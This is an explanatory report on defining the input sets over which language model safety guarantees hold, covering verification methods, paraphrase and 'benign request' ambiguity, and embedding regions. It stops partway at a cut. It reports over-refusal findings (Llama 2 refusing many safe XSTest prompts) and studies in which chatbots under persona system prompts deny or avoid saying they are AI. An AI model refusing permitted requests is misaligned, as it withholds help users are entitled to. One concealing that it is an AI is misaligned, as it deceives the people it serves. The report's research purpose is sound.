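# Defining the input set over which a language model safety property must hold

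## What is an input set, and why does a safety guarantee need one?

A safety guarantee for a language model is a claim that the model's output will meet some condition, called the safety property, for every input in a stated collection, called the input set. A hospital might want a guarantee that its chatbot never recommends a lethal dose, whatever a patient types. The input set is then all the text a patient could type. A shop might want a guarantee that its chatbot admits to being a machine whenever a customer asks. That input set contains every text in which a customer asks this, and although people recognise such questions easily enough, nobody has managed to define the set exactly.

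A proof needs an exactly defined set of inputs, so researchers substitute one for the informally described set that people care about. This report calls the substitute the formal set and the original the intended set. Researchers have defined formal sets by drawing regions around the numerical representations of sentences, listing permitted word swaps, asking other models for paraphrases, asking people to sort inputs by hand, sampling prompts from probability distributions, and sometimes including every possible prompt. A correct proof that a property holds on the formal set can still be little evidence that it holds on the intended set.

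### The form of a guarantee

Write M for the model, x for an input, S for the input set and P for the safety property. The guarantee is then:

> for all x in S, M(x) satisfies P.

This form comes from proofs about ordinary programs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes a property of a network f in three parts: {precondition} r ← f(x) {postcondition}. The property holds if, for every x that satisfies the precondition, the network's output r satisfies the postcondition. The notation resembles Hoare logic, a 1969 system for proving programs correct. The precondition defines the input set S, which contains every x that satisfies it.

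One of Albarghouthi's examples has the precondition x ≤ 0.1, a program that sets r to x + 1, and the postcondition r ≤ 1. The property fails because x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1. An input like this, which is in the set but produces a bad output, is a counterexample. If the precondition is changed to x ≤ 0, the same program satisfies the same postcondition.

Removing inputs from the input set S can never make a true guarantee false, and if S is empty, every guarantee over it is true. So if somebody announces that they have "verified" a model, we learn almost nothing until we know what S was.

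For some networks S is easy to state. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a controller that steers an aircraft away from intruders using a few measurements. One of its properties applies when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60. These bounds make S a box. S is harder to state for networks that take camera images, but *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does it for one case. It defines the relevant states of the world and how a camera turns each state into an image, then lets S be all the resulting images.

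For text, no set of measurements generates all the ways of asking a question. Even outside language, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, and that the usual workaround is to take small regions around the training examples. Albarghouthi reports that a number of people in verification think specification is harder than verification, and agrees.

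### What goes into a language model, and what comes out

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt is the whole sequence of tokens the model receives. In a deployed chatbot, the prompt includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and the user's latest message.

The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and other tools produce a single embedding for a whole sentence. Neural network verifiers operate on numbers, so embeddings are a natural starting point. But there are infinitely many vectors between the embeddings of two sentences that no sentence produces. A region of vectors also may not match the meanings it is supposed to represent, which is known as the embedding gap.

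To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so M(x) is a probability distribution over texts. P usually can't require every answer with a non-zero probability to be acceptable, since almost any string has some tiny chance of appearing. A developer can instead make the model always pick its most probable token, so that each prompt has one answer, or require the chance of an unacceptable answer to stay below, say, one in a thousand. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a verifier for language models, addresses the second kind of requirement. Its bounds also have to account for improbable answers, which sampling seldom finds.

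There are too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 20 tokens long is 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴. A tester who had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, the remaining 10²⁰ prompts would take about three thousand years to test at the same speed. Real prompts are also often much longer than 20 tokens.

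Clever testing works better than brute force, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from image recognition in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They used a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, to search for the most damaging small change to the pixels of a handwritten eight. The network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search over changes of the same size then found one that made the network classify it as a two.

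### How a verifier handles a whole set at once

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for all of S without checking each member separately. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each input number with a range and computes the resulting bounds on the output.

Suppose a neuron with two inputs, a and b, computes 2a + b and passes the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Let a lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and b anywhere between 2 and 3. The smallest possible sum is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output lies in [2, 5]. This simple arithmetic proves the property "the output is at least 1" for infinitely many inputs.

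For a whole layer with weight matrix W and constant term c, Gowal and colleagues track the centre μ and half-width r of each range. The new centres are Wμ + c and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. In the example, the centres are 0.5 and 2.5 and both half-widths are 0.5, which gives 3.5 ± 1.5, the same [2, 5]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

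The method is fast but imprecise. Albarghouthi considers a small network that computes x + (−x), which is always zero. For inputs in the range [0, 1], the method bounds x by [0, 1] and −x by [−1, 0], then adds them to get [−1, 1], because it doesn't track that both ranges came from the same x. The property "the output is below 0.5" is true, but these bounds can't prove it, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

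A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Complete methods split the problem into cases and may, at worst, have to enumerate all of them. Scoring in the annual competition for these tools reflects what users care about. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

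None of this transfers easily to large language models. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that verifiers that read a network's weights do not scale to current models, lose too much precision on them, and need access that companies do not give to their proprietary models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for language model agents, found no study that combined soundness, completeness and scalability.

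### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees discussed so far are worst-case guarantees, which hold for every member of S. A probabilistic guarantee instead bounds how often the property fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution D. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. D replaces S in such a guarantee, and the choice of D needs just as much scrutiny. In practice, researchers estimate the probability from a sample, so the claim also comes with a confidence level. Both kinds of guarantee, proved or statistically bounded, are certificates.

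The two kinds of guarantee suit different risks. If a million customers ask a shop's chatbot whether it is human, and their questions follow D, a 99% guarantee allows 10,000 wrong answers. The shop may accept that. The guarantee offers much less protection against an attacker, who does not draw from D and will search for prompts that fail.

The random draw of the prompt is also easy to confuse with the random draw of the answer. A 1% failure rate could mean that every wording fails once in a hundred tries, or that one wording in a hundred fails every time, which leaves the customers who use that wording with no protection.

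### A chatbot that must disclose that it is not human

In some places, the shop's problem is a legal one. Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025) obliges a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose that use if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out. That phrase defines an input set, but lawyers could disagree about which questions belong to it.

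In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) treat this duty as a verification problem. The chatbot, or the component that detects such questions, has to recognise "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?" and every other wording with the same meaning.

*The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) is the best-known attempt to collect those wordings. Gros, Li and Yu built the dataset from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from parts. Their toy example joins two openings ("are you a", "am i talking to a") to six nouns such as "chatbot" and "real person" to make 12 questions. They wrote the first version of the real grammar by hand, then surveyed 34 people for wordings they had missed. The resulting rules can generate more than 100,000 distinct strings. The dataset also has over 2,500 near misses, such as "do you like robots?"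 and "are you a doctor?", to which "I am a chatbot" would be an odd or insufficient reply.

### Five tests for an input set

Five questions are worth putting to any proposed set, for this example or any other:

1. Is membership exact, so that a program can decide for any input whether it is in the set?
2. Is coverage good, meaning that the formal set includes most of the intended set?
3. Is contamination low, meaning that few inputs in the formal set fall outside the intended set?
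4. Can anyone check the property over the set, by proof or by a statistical bound?
5. Does the set match what the deployed model receives?

An exact input set is easy to define, because any program that returns yes or no defines one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lets a second neural network help define the precondition, but that network's mistakes then become mistakes in the set. Even the best classifier that Gros and colleagues trained misclassified "r u an machine" with high confidence.

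Widening an input set to improve coverage risks adding contamination. Gros and colleagues collected 370 fresh utterances from 31 crowd workers, of which 143 were genuine questions about being human or a machine. The big grammar showed no contamination in this sample, since it accepted nothing as genuine that wasn't. But it recognised only 47.6% of the genuine questions, even though its set had 100,000 strings and its makers had already widened it with a survey. That figure probably understates how much of real usage the grammar covers, since some of the instructions asked workers for creative wordings, and a real customer is more likely to type "Are you human?". Coverage weighted by how often people use each wording would presumably be higher, though nobody measured it.

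Small finite input sets make the property easy to check. If the model always picks its most probable token, a developer can run it on all 100,000 strings within a day and have a worst-case guarantee over that set.

The match with deployment is the easiest of the five to overlook, because people tend to think of the input as only the user's question. The model also receives everything that comes before the question, including the system prompt, so a guarantee over bare questions does not carry over to the same questions asked under a persona. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models the identity question in 20 wordings under 35 system prompts, ten times each. With prompts like "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed almost every time. With a plain role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most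 of them. When the system prompt told the model not to admit to being an AI, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) found a similar drop across 16 open-weight models, from at least 99.8% of answers under neutral prompts to 36.2% when the model had a profession such as neurosurgeon, though Diep asked how the model had acquired its expertise, which is not quite the question in the Utah law.

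### Too small and too large

Suppose the developer takes the 12 toy questions as S and proves that the chatbot discloses that it is an AI in response to each. The guarantee is true but useless to a customer who types "r u an machine", which is not in S. A chatbot that gave scripted replies to those 12 questions and claimed to be human in every other conversation would satisfy the same guarantee.

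Now suppose the developer instead takes every prompt as S, with the property "the reply states that the speaker is an AI". The verifier soon finds a counterexample, such as a request for an omelette recipe that the chatbot answers with only the recipe. The property is false, but the chatbot has done nothing wrong. Removing such counterexamples would produce a chatbot that says it is an AI in every message. Restricting S to prompts that mention robots or humans helps only a little, because S would still include "do you like robots?". Albarghouthi similarly argues that requiring two networks to agree on every possible image is far too strong, since most combinations of pixels are noise and nobody cares how the networks classify them.

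The guarantee stays the same if we keep every prompt in S and move the trigger into the property, as in "if the user is asking whether this is a machine, the reply discloses". Somebody still has to define exactly when a user is asking. Weakening the property to "the reply never claims to be human" means it can reasonably apply to many more prompts, but it still fails when a user wants a line of dialogue for a human character. The set and the property have to fit each other, so changing one may require changing the other.

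Choosing an input set that is too small is probably more dangerous in practice than choosing one that is too large, because it produces a proof, which gives nobody a reason to look further. An overly large set produces counterexamples, and someone who checks them will notice that outputs such as the omelette recipe were fine. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the same problem one step earlier, when software translates an English requirement into formal logic. In the studies it covers, translations into one widely used logic were grammatically valid more than 90% of the time but had the right meaning in only 44% to 86% of cases, depending on how the method handled ambiguity. A sound verifier can still prove that a system meets a mistranslated requirement, and that proof gives false assurance.

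## Why are "benign requests" and "paraphrases of this prompt" hard to define as sets?

Developers often want a chatbot to behave the same way for every paraphrase of a prompt, or to answer every benign request, but neither "paraphrase" nor "benign request" defines an exact set. Texts can be more or less similar in meaning, and there is no natural point at which they stop being paraphrases. Whether a request is benign often depends on who is asking and why, which may not be clear from the text.

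### How close in meaning is a paraphrase?

In the strict sense, a paraphrase has exactly the same meaning as the original in different words. This definition would suit a verifier because every text would belong to exactly one group of equivalents. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so starting from any member gives the same group. But the groups would be tiny. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, note that full equivalence usually holds only between practically identical strings, and that some scholars deny it ever holds between different sentences.

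Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, require a paraphrase to have only approximately the same meaning as the original. For the sentence "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each", they accept versions in which the buses "accommodate" or "cram in" 40 students, although "cram in" adds a complaint. They also accept "might accommodate", although it expresses less certainty.

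Bhagat and Hovy then list 25 kinds of change that can produce an approximate paraphrase, such as swapping in a synonym, changing the tense, or replacing an action with its likely result. A program could apply many of these changes mechanically, but the results are not always paraphrases. Bhagat and Hovy applied each change to about ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym swaps, 70% of tense changes, and only 30% of swaps between a device and its operator ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off"). Their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

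Bhagat and Hovy conclude that the application probably determines which paraphrases are useful. They accept "Google bought YouTube" as a paraphrase of "Google must buy YouTube". The same change turns "I must take twenty of these pills" into "I took twenty of these pills", but a hospital chatbot should treat those messages differently because the person who took the pills may need an ambulance.

Two prompts could instead count as paraphrases when the same replies would be acceptable for both. Listing the set would then require working out the acceptable replies to each candidate prompt, which is already much of the work of checking the model.

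Whether two sentences are paraphrases also depends on context. If one person says "That book is mine" and another replies "That book is yours", the reply is a paraphrase, but if one person says both, the sentences contradict each other. Wegmann and colleagues call such a pair a context-dependent paraphrase, meaning the two excerpts are at least approximately equivalent in the given situation but not necessarily in every sensible one. They gave annotators 15 minutes of training and asked them to find such paraphrases in news interviews. In one interview, a guest said that maybe the money would help and the host answered that it couldn't hurt. Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. On 100 pairs, about half of them paraphrases, agreement was 0.32 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. On the other two sets of pairs it was 0.23 and 0.19.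 Wegmann and colleagues attribute the low agreement to pairs for which either answer is plausible.

Whether two prompts are paraphrases depends on the conversation before them. "Can I take two?" means the same as "Can I take two sleeping pills?" if the user has just been discussing sleeping pills, but not if they were discussing free samples.

### Small steps add up

Approximate sameness also lacks the transitivity that made strict sameness convenient. A can be close to B, and B close to C, when A isn't close to C. Bhagat and Hovy accept "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" as a paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", and "Google bought YouTube" as a paraphrase of "Google must buy YouTube". Chaining these paraphrases would equate being in talks to buy YouTube with being obliged to buy it.

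The shop's chatbot has the same problem. "Are you a chatbot?" is close to "Are you an automated assistant?", which is close to "Are you an assistant?", which is close to "Do you work here?" Each step is small, but the last question isn't about machines, and a human shop assistant could truthfully answer yes.

We can measure this drift with embeddings. The closeness of two embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which people usually read as unrelated meanings. Suppose a rewording counts as close when its similarity to the previous text is at least 0.95. Each rewording can then turn the vector by up to arccos(0.95) ≈ 18.2°. If every step turns it by the full 18.2° in the same direction, the similarity to the original after k steps is cos(k × 18.2°).

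| Rewordings | Angle from the original | Similarity to the original | Average similarity if each step turns in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2° | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 36.4° | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 54.6° | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 72.8° | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 91.0° | −0.02 | 0.77 |

In the worst case, five rewordings can therefore reach a sentence with essentially no similarity to the original. If each step turns in a random direction instead, the average similarity after k steps is 0.95ᵏ, which falls below one half only at the fourteenth step. A careful writer who keeps checking the original will probably drift less than that, but an attacker has good reason to look for chains that keep moving in the same direction. To guarantee a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original after five steps, we would have to require about 0.998 at each step.

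So defining a set of paraphrases this way requires choosing a starting text and a number of steps. With one step, the set contains only direct paraphrases of the starting text, so a neighbouring prompt has a different set. A certificate for the paraphrases of "Are you a chatbot?" doesn't cover all the paraphrases of "Are you an automated assistant?", even though each question is in the other's set. With unlimited steps, every text in a chain has the same set, but that set may include nearly everything anyone could write.

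Tightening the threshold reduces the drift but excludes more real paraphrases. In one of the interviews that Wegmann and colleagues collected, a guest said that this would be his 20th time as a television commentator for a papal mass, and the host replied that the guest had been doing this for a while. The similarity between the two full utterances was only 0.139, an angle of about 82 degrees, perhaps partly because the guest also said much that the host didn't paraphrase.

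### What makes a request benign?

People tend to define "benign" as the absence of harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that we call a text unsafe because it contains, say, offensive language, but we call it safe because we find nothing harmful in it, not because it discusses food. Benign requests are then whatever remains after we remove the harmful ones, so defining "benign" requires a complete list of harms.

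Even a complete list of texts would not define "benign requests", because the same words can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could type the same sentence. A set of texts can't include the shopkeeper's request and exclude the shoplifter's, because both are the same text. To separate them, the input set would have to pair each text with facts about the person asking, but the model usually receives only the text.

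To find out how much such facts matter, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *CASE-Bench*, attached contexts to harmful-looking queries and asked people to judge the combinations. According to *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses the data, 21 people judged each of 450 queries, drawn from 45 categories, in one safe and one unsafe context. *Useless but Safe?* keeps 41 of the categories and leaves out four in which context made little difference. Raters called every query about child-related crimes unsafe in both contexts, and their judgements didn't shift significantly for evading law enforcement, non-sexual explicit content or promoting stereotypes. For some requests, then, the text is enough to judge whether the request is safe.

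Earlier turns of a conversation can supply part of the missing context. "How much of it would kill him?" is a benign question from someone whose dog has just eaten chocolate, but not from someone who has been complaining about a neighbour. These cases can be separated only if the input set consists of whole conversations rather than single messages. Even then, users have to tell the truth about themselves, and they can easily lie, for example by claiming to own a shop when they want to shoplift.

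Honest users also leave relevant details out of their prompts. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that evaluators who knew a user's circumstances and evaluators who didn't gave significantly different safety scores to the same chatbot answers, especially when the user was highly vulnerable. Adding details to the prompt that users might realistically disclose didn't eliminate the difference. The study scored answers, not requests, but it suggests that a request can look benign to anyone who reads only the prompt and still call for special care.

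Rules about what is acceptable also differ by place and use. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) gives the example of a request about alcohol, which counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and as ordinary elsewhere. A journalist may need accurate descriptions of violence that a general-purpose chatbot would restrict. "Benign" therefore means "benign under a particular policy", and a guarantee about benign requests is incomplete unless it names that policy.

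Even when a named policy defines "benign", readers can interpret the policy differently. OpenAI's model specification includes the principle "assume best intentions" alongside safety restrictions, and the two conflict when a risky request might come from a legitimate researcher. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full specification and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the responses non-compliant, compared with 35.5% for o3. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than mistakes. They wrote the scenarios to force trade-offs between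 values, so agreement is presumably higher on everyday requests.

Readers can also disagree about how to apply a policy that sounds precise. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) distinguishes vague wording from "consequential ambiguity," which exists when ten people with different values and jobs would disagree about whether the same concrete case fits the policy. The second kind is the one that matters for an input set, because the set consists of concrete cases.

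### Borderline prompts and disagreeing raters

Researchers have built collections of prompts near the boundary, mainly to catch models that refuse too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 prompts that are clearly safe but resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Nobody disputes the labels, so the prompts are good counterexamples but reveal little about where the boundary lies. A year later, Cui and colleagues reported that newer models answered nearly all of them properly.

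Cui and colleagues collected prompts closer to the boundary between benign and harmful. They had a language model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, removed duplicates, and had the model rewrite each remaining prompt into five that should be harmless but still look suspicious. Three other language models then voted on whether each result was safe. The 80,000 prompts that passed include a request for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered, which could come from a cautious saver or from someone hiding money in a divorce.

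The voting judges wrongly rejected 4% of safe prompts and wrongly accepted 16% of harmful ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 100 of every 1,000 candidates are harmful, the judges accept 16 of those and 864 of the 900 safe ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful. Among 80,000 accepted prompts, that would be about 1,450. The true number should be smaller, since fewer than 10% of the candidates were harmful, but a worst-case guarantee that the model answers every prompt in the set would require it to answer the harmful ones too.

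Human raters don't agree much better. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters judge whether a chatbot's last reply was safe in 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke it. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings for each conversation. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the crowd did. The conversations were difficult by design, and the raters judged replies, not requests, so we can't assume the 34% applies to ordinary prompts. But in difficult cases like these, the choice of who judges can change about a third of the labels.

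Oesterling and colleagues studied the same ratings to find out why raters disagreed. Some had misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had behaved badly, even when the chatbot had replied well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Groups also differed. When a user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly moved on to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe. Better instructions can fix misunderstandings and a more detailed policy can fill gaps, but careful people with different values would still disagree.

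### When the filter under test defines the set

"Benign" has no exact definition, and using a classifier's labels in place of one can make a guarantee true by definition. Suppose a chatbot consists of a filter, which refuses every prompt it labels harmful, and a model that answers all the others. Let S be the set of prompts that the filter labels benign, and let the property be "the chatbot does not refuse". This property holds over S for any filter. If the filter labelled everything except recipes harmful, S would contain only recipes, and the chatbot would answer them all. The guarantee that the chatbot refuses every prompt the filter labels harmful is also true by definition, even if the filter labels nothing harmful and the chatbot therefore answers every prompt.

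A filter can still define a useful input set if the property concerns something the filter doesn't judge. "For every prompt that the filter passes, the model never recommends a lethal dose" is an informative guarantee, because the filter doesn't decide which doses are lethal. The guarantee also covers exactly the prompts that reach the model.

Partial circularity is harder to notice. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, including the three that had voted on which prompts to count as harmful. They rejected Claude 3 Opus as a judge because they found it overly conservative and too often at odds with the others. It later refused 91.0% of the prompts in the benchmark's hard subset. With different judges, some of those prompts might have counted as harmful, and the refusals as correct. Cui and colleagues reply that a model's skill as a judge is distinct from its tendency to refuse. Their result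 for Gemini 1.5 Pro supports this, since it was a judge and still refused 88.0% of the hard subset.

The hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that passed the vote but that at least three leading models refused. High refusal rates on it therefore partly result from how its prompts were chosen, and Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a guide to normal use. Models also refuse harmful prompts more often than safe ones, so any harmful prompts the judges missed would tend to end up in the hard subset unless somebody removed them.

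Using a separate judge helps only partly, because the judge may not follow the policy it is given. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 language models a safety policy and asked them to label prompts. The models were about as accurate without the policy, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training. The researchers then changed the policy, for example by making every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On one multilingual set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels, but they changed about 5%. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the definitions, the judges adapted more than twice as well. So a developer can give a judge a policy and still end up with a set that reflects the policy of the company that trained the judge. If the model under test had similar training, it may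 share the judge's mistakes.

Paraphrases raise the same difficulty if the embeddings that define S come from the model under test.

### Three responses to a vague boundary

A developer can draw a sharp line anyway, record degrees of membership, or claim the guarantee only for clear cases.

A sharp line, such as a similarity threshold, a majority vote or a detailed rulebook, gives the verifier an exact set and other people something definite to criticise. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from law that could make a rulebook more consistent: rewriting ambiguous rules until readers disagree less, and adding instructions on how to interpret them, much as judges follow established conventions when they read a statute. But nearly identical prompts can end up on opposite sides of a sharp line, and people who would have drawn it elsewhere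 get no say. A majority vote, for example, discards the objections of people who are outvoted, and Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority called safe.

No single line between safe and unsafe prompts will suit every dataset either. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety filter with a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. To find such cases, the Qwen team trained a stricter and a looser version of the filter and collected the examples on which the two disagreed. Users can then count controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report measures performance by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest model scored 91.4 out of 100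 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently drew the line in different places.

Degrees of membership keep more information about rater disagreement than a yes-or-no label does. Let m(x) be the share of raters who call prompt x benign, and let S(t) be the set of prompts for which m(x) is at least t. Raising t can only remove prompts from the set, so a guarantee that holds at one value of t also holds at every higher value. A developer can then report the lowest value at which the property holds, and readers can judge whether it is low enough. For example, if the model wrongly refuses a prompt that 70% of raters call benign, but no prompt that a larger share call benign, the guarantee holds for every t above 0.7.

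This approach needs many ratings. Aroyo and colleagues, who publish their raters' votes as distributions instead of single labels, had 36,400 usable ratings for 350 conversations. With fewer raters, the degrees are imprecise. If nine of 20 people accept a paraphrase, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. The degree also doesn't show why raters disagreed, since m(x) = 0.7 could mean that 30% of them misread the instructions or that 30% had a serious objection. Nobody has rated most of the prompts a verifier would need to consider, so a model has to predict the ratings, which brings back the problem of the judge.

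Claiming the guarantee only for clear cases avoids most of these disputes. The developer can promise that the chatbot answers clearly benign requests and refuses clearly harmful ones, and can make a weaker promise for everything in between, such as never recommending a lethal dose. Few inputs are then wrongly included, and people will accept the counterexamples as real failures. But somebody still has to decide which cases are clear, and coverage can become very poor. Wegmann and colleagues decided against keeping only clear paraphrases because most of what remained would have been uninteresting, practically identical strings. For benign requests, the stronger promises don't cover a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting or a shoplifter who has learned to phrase the question as a shopkeeper would.

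## What does a region around a sentence's embedding contain?

A small region around a sentence's embedding can serve as an exact replacement for "sentences that mean about the same as this one". Verifiers handle such regions well, but because of the embedding gap, almost none of the vectors in a region come from sentences. In the most thorough experiments so far, regions that contained many new wordings were much harder to verify than the easiest regions, which contained hardly any.

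### Why small regions suit images

A digital image is already a list of numbers, the brightnesses of its pixels. Changing each brightness by at most a small amount ε gives another image that looks the same to a person and should get the same label. Casadio and colleagues point out that every point in this space of pixel values corresponds to a valid image. So a small region around an image has little contamination, and any counterexample in it is an image that someone could show to the network.

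A region around an image of one handwritten eight doesn't include eights in other people's handwriting, or even the same eight moved a few pixels to the left. This limited coverage matters less if the aim is to stop an attacker who makes invisible changes to the pixels.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. No sentence lies one hundredth of the way from "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a doctor?", but there are points between their embeddings, so researchers defined the regions in embedding space instead.

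### Balls around words

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues presented the first such verifier for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tested it on transformers with one to three layers that classified reviews as positive or negative. The verifier let one word's embedding move up to a distance ε in any direction, kept the other words fixed, and searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the label would not change.

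The main difficulty is that a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different words, multiply pairs of numbers that can both vary. Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two linear functions. If x lies between l and u, and y lies between l′ and u′, then:

> l′x + ly − ll′ ≤ xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′

The lower bound holds because (x − l)(y − l′) can't be negative, and the upper bound holds because (x − l)(u′ − y) can't be negative either. The verifier passes these bounds from layer to layer. The bounds are much tighter than plain intervals, but they still loosen with depth.

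To see how much the bounds loosen, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. For the most sensitive word in a Yelp review, this distance averaged 0.695 in the one-layer model, and the verifier certified a radius of 0.384. In the three-layer model, the distance was 0.826, but the certified radius was only 0.042, and interval bound propagation certified about 0.0000000004. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used 2018 transformer, because they considered large pre-trained models too hard to verify tightly.

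A radius of 0.042 guarantees something about text only if the ball contains another word's embedding, because a writer can only replace a word with another word. Even then, trying every possible replacement, as Shi and colleagues did only for comparison, is enough to check changes to a single word. The ball could be more useful for changes to several words, where there are too many combinations to try. With a vocabulary of 30,000, two positions allow 900 million. But the certified radius in the three-layer Yelp model fell to 0.023 when the embeddings of two words could change at once.

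DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues published in 2021, certified larger radii and worked on larger networks. It replaces intervals with zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments. A zonotope can represent two quantities' dependence on the same input, so it avoids the error that interval arithmetic makes with x + (−x). *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) mentions that DeepT also constrains the sum of the attention weights. This sum is always 1, a fact that interval arithmetic doesn't use. DeepT proves more about each ball but doesn't change which words the ball contains.

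### Balls, cubes and boxes

A researcher can choose among several shapes:

- An **ε-ball** contains every vector whose straight-line distance from the centre is at most ε.
- An **ε-cube** contains every vector in which each coordinate differs from the centre's by at most ε. Some papers call this a ball too, because it is one if we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate.
- A **convex hull** is the smallest shape that contains a chosen set of vectors and every straight line between its own points. It consists of all the weighted averages of those vectors.
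- A **hyper-rectangle** is a box with a separate range for each coordinate, from the smallest value among the chosen vectors to the largest.
- A **rotated hyper-rectangle** is a box drawn after turning the axes to line up with the directions in which the data vary most.

Suppose three wordings have the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0), (1, 1.1) and (2, 2), which lie almost on a diagonal line. The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes is a square with an area of 4, and its corner at (2, 0) is far from all three. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the box becomes a thin strip with an area of 0.2. Their convex hull is a triangle with an area of 0.1.

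Casadio and colleagues call the convex hull the ideal shape, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of dimensions. They instead use rotated boxes, which need little computation and which every verifier accepts. The hull is also too thin when there are few wordings. Seven vectors in a 30-dimensional space have a hull with at most six dimensions, so an eighth wording would almost never fall exactly inside it. Some of the box's extra space is therefore needed to include new wordings.

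### How far a small cube reaches

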